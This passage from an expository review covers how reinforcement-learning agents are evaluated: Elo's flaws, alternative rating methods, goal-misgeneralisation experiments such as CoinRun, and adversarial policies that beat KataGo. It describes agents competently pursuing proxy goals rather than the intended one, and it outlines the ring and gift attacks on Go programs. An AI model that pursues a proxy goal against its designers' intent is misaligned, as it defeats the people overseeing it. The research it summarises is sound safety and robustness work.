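Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a strength u and a consistency v, and predicting results from vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ). Consistent players reliably beat weaker opponents and lose to stronger ones. Player 1 is strong but inconsistent, and the new model ranks all three players correctly. The model can also be used as a test, since the main pattern in a game may be cyclic if some consistencies have to be negative to fit the results. When the researchers applied it to real games, they found that how badly Elo fails depends a good deal on the game. In millions of online games between strong chess players,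 the pattern was fully transitive once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times. In the strategy game StarCraft II, it was less transitive even for pairs with over 200 games.

### Copied opponents and uneven schedules

Elo ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.9, all three agents have an average win probability of 0.5. Adding an exact copy of C, which beats the original half the time, raises B's average to about 0.63 and lowers A's to about 0.37.

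| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against copy of C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | 0.5 | 0.50 |

B now has the highest rating and A the lowest, though no agent has changed. The fitted ratings put B 144 points above A, which implies that B wins 70% of their games, but A actually wins 90%. This could easily happen by accident because researchers often save many versions of one agent during training and rate them all together. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that such distortions can also misdirect training methods that use Elo to decide which agents to keep.

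Copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only about 63% of the time, because the many close games against B outweigh the one-sided games between A and C.

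Adding a copy of an opponent is much like scheduling more games against that opponent, and the schedule alone can change the ratings. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that if the implied gaps don't add up, there are always two schedules that lead to different final ratings. In the A, B and C cycle, if A and C never meet, A is rated 382 points above B, and B 382 points above C. If A and B never meet instead, B is rated highest and A lowest. The paper also proves that any fixed schedule leads to a single set of final ratings, provided that it links all the players directly or through others.

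Tang and colleagues show that this can happen even when the players have a clear order of merit. They imagine five players, numbered from best to worst. Player 3 plays only player 5 and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 plays player 1, almost always losing, and player 4, winning 70% of the time. Players 4 and 5 also play each other and are nearly equal. Elo ratings fitted to these games put player 3 about 640 points above player 2, although player 2 would win 60% of games between them. When the researchers simulated 10,000 games, the confidence intervals for players 2 and 3 were far apart. More games on the same schedule would narrow the intervals without correcting the error.

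### Why Elo often predicts well anyway

These examples come from theory or small pools, but Tang and colleagues also tested Elo's model on eight large collections of results, most of them from human players. They split the games in half, fitted ratings to one half, and checked whether those ratings could improve an Elo-type model fitted to the other half. If Elo's model were correct and the ratings never changed, they would not help. They helped significantly in six collections. In the other two, on the card game Hearthstone and on people's votes between chatbots, this test detected no significant improvement, but another test detected cyclic patterns, so the researchers rejected Elo's model on all eight.

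With such large collections, a statistical test can detect departures too small to matter, so they also measured how well different ratings predict the next game. They used logarithmic loss, which is highest for confident predictions that turn out wrong. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693.

| Collection | Games per player | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Separate win rate for each pair |
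|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Renju (a board game) | 50 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbots | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Plain Elo beat the multidimensional rating on five of the eight collections, though only slightly on the chatbots. The researchers also tried Glicko and TrueSkill, two relatives of Elo that track how uncertain each rating is. Counting these, the best rating with a single skill value per player beat the multidimensional rating on every collection except Hearthstone.

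Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a rating system's total loss into two parts:

total loss = model error + regret

Model error is the loss that would remain with the best fixed ratings, chosen with hindsight. Regret is the extra loss from learning the ratings as the games come in. A richer model has less model error because it can represent more patterns, but it tends to have more regret because it has more numbers to learn. The tennis data contain 7,245 players, and therefore more than 26 million possible pairs, but only 190,230 games. A system that learns a separate win rate for each pair has no data on nearly all of them, and its predictions are hardly better than tossing a coin.

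Elo gives each player a single rating and updates it by online gradient descent, a standard method with a guarantee that holds even when the model is wrong or players' skills change. With N players and T games, Elo's average regret is at most a constant times √(N/T), so quadrupling the number of games per player halves the bound. The researchers know of no such general guarantee for multidimensional Elo.

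In simulated games with known win rates, run to check this explanation, Elo did best when there were few games per player, while richer models could overtake it when there were many. On real data, the richer models' regret remained large until there were roughly a thousand games per player. Even plenty of data doesn't guarantee that richer models win. In the chatbot collection, which is the densest, the best multidimensional ratings chosen with hindsight barely improved on the best Elo ratings.

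This is a good defence of Elo for websites with thousands of players who rarely meet, but it is weaker for reinforcement learning, where researchers often compare a few agents and can run as many games as their computing budget allows. Multidimensional Elo did predict better on results from 888 agents that DeepMind trained for StarCraft II. For eight Go programs, researchers could simply publish the whole table of win rates.

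Separate evidence supports using Elo to rank agents across many tasks. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find a good ranking with as few tests as possible. At each step, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives their scores, and updates its ranking. The researchers compared many such algorithms on eight Atari players, including a human and a random player, over 57 games. They simulated the scores from published averages and standard deviations. Elo counted the higher score in each comparison as a win.

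Averaged over 10,000 steps, Elo put about 1% of agent pairs in the wrong order. Soft Condorcet optimisation, a newer method based on voting theory, got 0.8% wrong, and its lead was clearer when only the top three agents mattered. Ranking agents by their average score, after rescaling each game to a common range, got 26% wrong. Elo was also consistently reliable on artificial data, though the simple average did best there.

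Nobody knows the true order of the Atari agents, so the researchers took as correct the ranking that disagrees least with the 57 single-game rankings. That standard ignores the size of each win, which favours Elo over averages. It favours soft Condorcet optimisation even more, because that method minimises a smoothed version of the same disagreement. The experiment is good evidence that Elo finds a consensus ranking quickly, but much weaker evidence that a consensus ranking is the right goal.

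### Nash averaging, deviation ratings and voting

Several alternatives to Elo aim to produce ratings that don't change when copies of an agent are added to the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, in which two imaginary players each choose a mixture of agents from the pool, each trying to beat the other's mixture. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads weight most evenly across agents. It then rates each agent by how well it does against the equilibrium mixture.

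In the A, B and C cycle, the equilibrium gives each agent a third of the weight. Adding a copy of C splits C's third between the two copies and leaves all the agents tied. If the results are transitive, all the weight goes to the best agent. Each rating then measures how well an agent does against the best one, so adding weak agents doesn't change the existing ratings.

The equilibrium used in Nash averaging can jump when the results barely change. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' three-agent examples, a tiny shift in the win rates moves one agent from level with the others to the equivalent of 260 Elo points behind the leader. Nash averaging can also rate agents across tasks, with one imaginary player choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks on which they do worst. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, the human among them tied with the best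 programs, and they concluded that the usual set of games favours what programs are good at. But every agent with any weight in an equilibrium must tie for first place, so the tie shows only that the human was hard to replace on some of the hardest games. In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues objected that such ratings may rest on a few tasks and can change a lot when an agent joins or leaves the pool. Nash averaging also did badly in the 2026 ranking experiment.

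Nash averaging works only for contests between two sides in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players and to games in which players' interests partly coincide. The method uses a joint plan from which no player expects to gain by committing in advance to another fixed strategy. A strategy's rating is the change in payoff a player could expect from switching to it, which is never above zero. Many plans may qualify, so the method chooses one that makes the largest of these changes as low as possible, then the next largest, and so on. This produces a single set of ratings, which doesn't change when copies of a strategy are added.

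Marris and colleagues applied the method to language models using a game in which two players each choose a model and a third, rewarded for telling the models apart, chooses the task. On a benchmark with 18 tasks, four leading models of 2024 tied for first place. Each had a speciality, such as generating code for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and summarising for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Elo ranked the models in a single order that depended on the mix of tasks.

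Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) show in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* how much Elo ratings can depend on the mix of questions. They compared 17 models on 500 questions, then added copies of questions on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After 250 additions, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking but was still first under two equilibrium-based ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, so its initial lead may mean little, but its fall doesn't depend on whether that lead was deserved. In a simulation where developers kept adding whichever model got the highest Elo rating, the models specialised more and more in the skill the questions tested most often.

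Lanctot and colleagues' 2023 paper uses voting methods instead, treating each task as a voter who ranks the agents, so the evaluator never has to put points in Pong and points in Breakout on the same scale. An agent that ranks above each rival on a majority of tasks is called the Condorcet winner. In one of their examples with five sporting events, agent C is the Condorcet winner, but Elo rates A and C equally because A beats the weakest agent more often than C does.

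Some voting rules always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, and others guarantee that if two separate sets of tasks agree on the best agent, the combined set will too. No rule that names a definite winner can do both. Lanctot and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, which avoid the conflict by choosing the winner at random, with set probabilities. Adding copies of an agent also doesn't distort the result. Like Elo, however, all these rules ignore margins of victory.

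The designers disagree about whether copies of a task should affect a rating. Liu and colleagues think a rating should ignore them, since anyone can flood an open website with similar questions. Lanctot and colleagues answer that an evaluator who cares more about some tasks should be able to count them more than once. The first position seems reasonable for a public leaderboard, which has to withstand manipulation, and the second for a company that is choosing an agent for its own work and knows which tasks it needs done.

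All of these methods work from match results, so none can distinguish agents whose results are identical. Two Go programs with the same win rate against each opponent in the pool count as copies, even if one builds territory quietly and the other attacks at every chance. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging has a similar limit for tasks. It cannot tell environments apart if their differences don't affect how the tested agents perform.

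The methods can also give equal ratings to agents that users would want to tell apart. Suppose that a player who picks moves at random joins three who always choose rock, paper or scissors. All four win half their games on average, counting a draw as half a win, and Elo, Nash averaging and deviation ratings all rate them equally. But an opponent who notices the pattern can beat the rock player every time, while no opponent can expect to average more than half a win per game against the random player. The full table of results shows the rock player's weakness because the pool includes a paper player. A pool of Go programs may include no opponent that exploits a program's weakness, in which case neither the table nor the ratings show it. Measuring an agent's exploitability, the amount that the best possible opponent could gain against it, requires new games against opponents chosen or trained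 to beat it.

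## Experiments that change the environment

If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a level, an agent that has learned to fetch the coin and one that has learned to run right earn the same reward. Running more episodes won't distinguish them, but moving the coin will. In experiments of this kind, researchers train an agent and confirm that it scores well, then change one feature of the environment and check, without further training, whether its behaviour still serves the task. The change puts the agent in states it didn't meet in training, and its earlier average return gives no evidence about how it behaves there.

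### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. The player's character starts on the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates an endless supply of levels, so memorising a few doesn't help, but the coin is always on the far right.

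In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, until the agents reliably reached the coin, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They distinguish this from capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Reward is low in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell them apart from the score alone. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

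The researchers also give a formal test of whether an agent was heading for some goal or following an arbitrary rule linking observations to actions. It calculates how probable the agent's trajectory is under each explanation, averaged over all possible goals or all possible rules. If the reward is low but the trajectory is more probable under the goal explanation, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. On a 20-by-20 grid, the test put the probability of goal-directedness at 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old position, and at about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route. The researchers generated these paths from simple rules, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. For CoinRun, they relied on watching the agents.

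Even a score from a changed environment needs a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it. Its slightly higher score may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

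The agents might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been, rather than simply running right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agents reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. The network also had a second output, used in training, that estimated future reward. This estimate peaked just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. A single agent had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin, using the rightward direction to choose its actions and the wall to predict reward.

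Such substitutes can also be steps towards the real goal. In another of their games, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

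The CoinRun problem was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could handle coins placed anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game, where agents trained with cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. In each case the researchers knew which coincidence to break because they had created it or noticed it beforehand.

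### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, the coincidence was part of the game itself, and researchers had trained agents on the game for years without noticing it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found it in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using an agent that starts from a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses an action with a decision tree that a person can follow. When the researchers followed the tree, they found that the agent based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

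This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The paddle therefore follows the ball with a small delay, and the correlation between their heights is above 99%. An agent that keeps its own paddle level with the opponent's will be nearly level with the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide. The agent wins points whether it follows the ball or the paddle, so training doesn't discourage the shortcut.

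Delfosse and colleagues then made the enemy invisible but kept it playing. The ball was still visible, so an agent that tracked it would have played as well as before. Both the readable agents and ordinary neural networks dropped to about the level of random play.

In a second version, the enemy stands still after it returns the ball, so its paddle is misleading just when the agent has to get into position. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score of agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, fell from 16.0 to −12.6 on this version. Random play scores −20.1, so the agents could still return some balls.

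Observers had missed the problem partly because of importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent were playing properly. Such maps show that an object affects the choice but not how the agent uses it, and people assumed the rest from their own idea of how to play Pong.

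The ball provides enough information to play Pong. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemy from the list of objects the readable agent could use, the agent learned to play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible enemy.

They describe the shortcut as a misaligned goal, but this fits Pong less well than CoinRun. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level can clearly still navigate, whereas a Pong agent that can't see its opponent shows no such skill. The simplest explanation is that the Pong agent had a poor method of locating the ball. The practical lesson is much the same, since its 16 points in ordinary Pong had looked like evidence that it could track the ball.

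### Walking robots that ignore their sensors

A controller that uses no information at all from the environment can help to show what a score requires. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built one for simulated walking robots. Each joint simply swings back and forth:

desired joint position = a × sin(θ + φ) + b

Here *a* is the size of the swing, *b* its centre, and *φ* (phi) the joint's timing relative to the other joints. The phase *θ* (theta) advances with time, at one speed during the first half of each swing and at another during the second. The controller is called open-loop because the robot's state never feeds back into it, so all the movements could be calculated in advance. It has about a dozen adjustable numbers, compared with thousands for a typical network. The researchers tuned them by trial and error,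 using only the total return.

They compared it with four learning methods on five standard tasks, training each ten times for a million steps. ARS is a simple random search, and DDPG is an older algorithm on which many later ones build. These are the average returns:

| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 |
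| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 |

(PPO's results for Hopper and Walker are identical, down to the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.)

The oscillators beat every other method on Swimmer and were roughly comparable to PPO overall, but SAC scored far higher on the other four tasks. On Hopper, DDPG averaged 1,240 and the oscillators 1,241, even though DDPG's network reacts to its sensors and the oscillators have none.

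Raffin and colleagues added random noise to one sensor reading, or replaced it with zero or a large constant. SAC's return fell rapidly, and the other learned policies also got worse, PPO and ARS least. The oscillators were necessarily unaffected because they don't use the sensor. (A low-level controller does read the joint positions to set the motor forces, but the researchers treat it as part of the robot.) When they trained SAC with noise on that sensor from the start, it learned to disregard the reading and still did well. Ordinary SAC had therefore come to depend on a reading it didn't need, and its return in the undisturbed simulator did not reveal this dependence.

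Random pushes, a different disturbance, reduced the oscillators' return too, and the oscillators can't recover from a fall because they can't sense it. Which policy is more robust depends on the type of disturbance, so a single robustness score would have the same weakness as a single performance score.

The last test moved policies from a simulator to a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, with springs in its joints. In simulation, SAC walked at 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators at 0.55. On the real robot, SAC walked at 0.04 and the oscillators at 0.36. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked well in the simulator but could damage real motors. The researchers left out the usual precautions, such as varying the simulator during training, which put SAC at a disadvantage. Even so, the test shows that speed in simulation was a poor guide to which policy would walk faster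 on the real robot.

Cherep and colleagues cite these experiments to argue for behavioural tests. They also cite Voelcker and colleagues (2024), who found that standard algorithms ranked differently on two apparently equivalent versions of a task.

### Easier games and human players

One objection to all these experiments is that if a changed environment is harder, a lower score may show only that the agent's skills transfer poorly. A good tennis player may play badly on ice, but that doesn't mean the player was pursuing the wrong goal on grass.

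One reply is to make the game easier and check with human players that it is easier. HackAtari does this for Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari alters a game's memory while it runs. It can stop the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, or remove the monkeys and falling coconuts in Kangaroo.

The first *HackAtari* paper tested PPO agents and people who had practised only the original games. It also trained new PPO agents on the changed games, which is a useful control that later work left out. Some of the average scores were:

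| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | PPO trained on change | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, enemy stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
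| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

In the first four rows, the agents trained on the changed game did about as well as the original agents did on the original game. The same kind of network can therefore learn the changed games, so the original agents failed because of what they had learned, not because the task had become too hard. The comparison with people is less clear, partly because their scores come from as few as three players per game. In Pong, people's scores held steady when the enemy stood still, but they were about the same as the agents' scores after their sharp drop.

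The last two rows look the most dramatic but are the weakest evidence, because agents trained without the enemies or barrels also scored zero. These versions are easier for people but evidently not for PPO. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo. As Delfosse and colleagues explain, punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Removing the monkeys removes this source of reward, so an agent that then scores nothing may have learned exactly what the original reward encouraged.

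Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the project to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. They tested six kinds of deep-learning agent, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, on 17 games with one to four variations each. They also tested agents that work from lists of objects. For each agent they calculated

performance change = (margin on changed game − margin on original) / margin on original

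where the margin is the agent's score minus that of random play on the same version. A result of −50% means that the agent lost half of its lead over random play, and −100% that it did no better than random.

To compare the agents with people, the researchers chose 15 games and one variation of each. They recruited players online and report their number as 128 in one part of the paper and 134 in another. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. People scored higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games, and much higher in 11 of them. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15, and the other deep-learning agents lost even more.

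People also got worse on two games. Their scores fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but gives a larger reward for each robbery. Their scores fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man when the maze changed, though less than any deep-learning agent's. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired, or that they had memorised a safe route through the old maze. If the second explanation is right, people had relied on memorisation, as the agents are accused of doing. The researchers still describe all 15 variations as simplifications, which the results for Ms. Pac-Man don't support.

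The researchers picked variations on which most agents did badly and on which they expected people to do well, so 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents fail when a game gets easier. People played the variation last, after half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' networks were frozen. A fairer design would have had some people play the original again in the final session. The losses are also relative, and IMPALA still scored above the expert human level on average across its variations despite losing so much.

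Even so, the whole difference is hard to attribute to practice. Several variations are tiny or remove obstacles, and stopping the cars in Freeway makes the crossing trivial. Agents that worked from lists of objects were largely unaffected by colour changes but still lost a lot of performance on most gameplay changes. The best of them, which choose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

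The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. Easier games show that a lower score needn't come from a harder task, and retraining shows that the agent can learn the changed game. Neither result shows that the agent had a wrong goal. An agent may fail on an easier game because its network has never processed such images, which would be poor transfer. We can conclude that the goal was wrong only if the agent competently does something else, as in CoinRun and the game with the keys.

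Whether an agent's behaviour in a changed environment is wrong depends on what the designer intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training reward was the same for both goals.

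### Measuring what an agent prefers

Offering an agent a choice shows what it pursues more directly than waiting for it to fail. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 298 agents. Each learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Some agents then trained on a second goal, and some trained with another object present that earned no reward. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairings of 24 objects. These objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. The researchers ran 100 episodes per pairing and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either, within 200 steps.

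Training had never required the agents to choose between such objects, so they could have behaved erratically. To check, Brown and Young fitted separate Elo ratings for each agent, treating the objects as the players. If the agent reached the red cross before the blue ring, the cross won. Ratings fitted to three quarters of the pairings predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the rest, excluding near-ties, so the preferences were mostly transitive. Elo is useful here because it summarises what one agent does across hundreds of situations, rather than how well it performs.

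Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. One trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage mostly strengthened the preference for that feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to favour red more, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. These agents had the same final task, and their return on it wouldn't show which other objects they would choose.

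Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. In their model, every object has a value v, which is the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape. With objects A and B in the maze, the predicted chance of reaching A first is

e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on a goal moves its value towards a fixed level and shifts the values of other objects according to how similar they are to it. A second stage starts from the values at the end of the first. The similarities, the fixed level and the starting value are 57 numbers in total, and they are the same for all 298 agents.

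With the fitted numbers, full training on a red cross gives the red cross a value of 1.43, a blue cross 0.57, and a red diamond −0.94. The model therefore predicts that an agent offered the blue cross and the red diamond will reach the blue cross first in about 56% of mazes, the red diamond first in 12%, and neither in 32%.

Across all agents and pairings, again excluding near-ties, the model correctly predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time. This fell to 79.03% when the researchers left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescaled the rest. Both figures are for the agents used to fit the model, but its error hardly rose on held-out training histories. On the first measure, a version that used only the last stage of training was right 77.28% of the time. A version that used both goals but not their order was right 87.10% of the time, so order made little difference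 overall, although it had clear effects in particular cases.

These are good predictions, but for a very simple world. All the agents had the same type of network and learned with PPO, and Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Their objects also differ in just two ways, both known in advance. In Pong, by contrast, nobody had thought that an agent might follow the height of the enemy's paddle until researchers found a readable agent doing it.

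## Experiments that change the opponent or the partner

In a two-player game, the other player is part of the environment. Changing that player puts an agent in unfamiliar states, just as moving a coin does, but an opponent can also search for the states the agent handles worst.

### The average and the worst case

Suppose that agent A plays opponent B many times. Let u(B, A) be B's average result, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A best response to A is a strategy with the highest possible u(B, A), and A's exploitability is how much that strategy gains compared with perfect play on both sides:

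exploitability(A) = max over B of u(B, A) − v

Here v is the value of the game, B's average result if both players play perfectly. It is 0.5 in a game that favours neither side. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability is 0.5 for a player who always chooses rock and 0 for one who chooses at random.

Nobody can calculate a best response in a game as large as Go. But any opponent that beats A gives a lower bound on A's exploitability, since the best response must do at least as well.

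Suppose that agents P and Q each play the same three opponents and win these shares of their games:

| Agent | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 95% | 5% | 65% | 5% |
| Q | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The two averages are equal, so if P and Q also split their games against each other evenly, a round-robin tournament gives them equal Elo ratings. But opponent 3 wins 95% of its games against P, so P's exploitability is at least 0.45. None of the three opponents beats Q, so we can't infer Q's exploitability from these games. It could be as high as P's if the pool lacks an opponent that exploits Q.

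A high average win rate limits how badly an agent can do against any opponent it has met. With n opponents and an average win rate of m, the lowest win rate is at least 1 − n(1 − m). An average of 99% over three opponents guarantees at least 97% against each. The same average over 100 opponents guarantees nothing, because the agent might lose every game to one of them.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

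Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents, called adversarial policies, against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Earlier researchers had trained adversarial policies against simulated robots, but those robots performed worse than humans, so their weaknesses were perhaps unsurprising. KataGo looked like a much harder target because it plays far better than any professional and learned by playing against itself, which ought to expose any trick that is easy to find.

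KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. The adversary had a similar design but learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only its own moves as training data. During its search, the adversary predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network, which requires running the network but not seeing its weights.

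An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions. Each time the adversary was winning often enough, they made KataGo stronger, first by using later versions and then by giving it more search.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left stones inside KataGo's territory, which cancelled KataGo's points there under the computer rules in use, and KataGo passed without removing them. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, which defeated the attack completely, and trained a second adversary.

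The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Wang and colleagues call this a cyclic attack because of the ring's shape. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

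The adversary beats KataGo in 97.3% of games and KataGo beats human amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary, which is a poor Go player. The 97.3% win rate implies an Elo lead of 623 points over KataGo, so Elo would wrongly predict that the adversary easily beats amateurs too. This cycle is surprising because some researchers had argued that cycles become less important in games like Go as players get stronger.

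The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had not trained against. These rates are low, but an ordinary amateur would expect to win almost no games against either program.

People did better with the method than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other programs.

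The weakness was already partly known. KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalls testing other programs when people first noticed the problem with circular groups, in about 2020 or 2021, and finding that they shared it. But knowing that a program misjudges certain positions doesn't give a player a reliable way to reach them.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

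In December 2022, KataGo's team began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even when the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50% more training, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. They did this because KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network, which builds up its picture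 of the board from small neighbourhoods, might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups.

They trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
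| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. The other attacks are variants of the ring that differ in details such as its size and the stones inside it, and people find them about equally easy to defend against. The defended programs had evidently learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general. The transformer's defeat shows that convolutional networks are not the whole cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play.

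The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and stopping any one known attack needed little computation. During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

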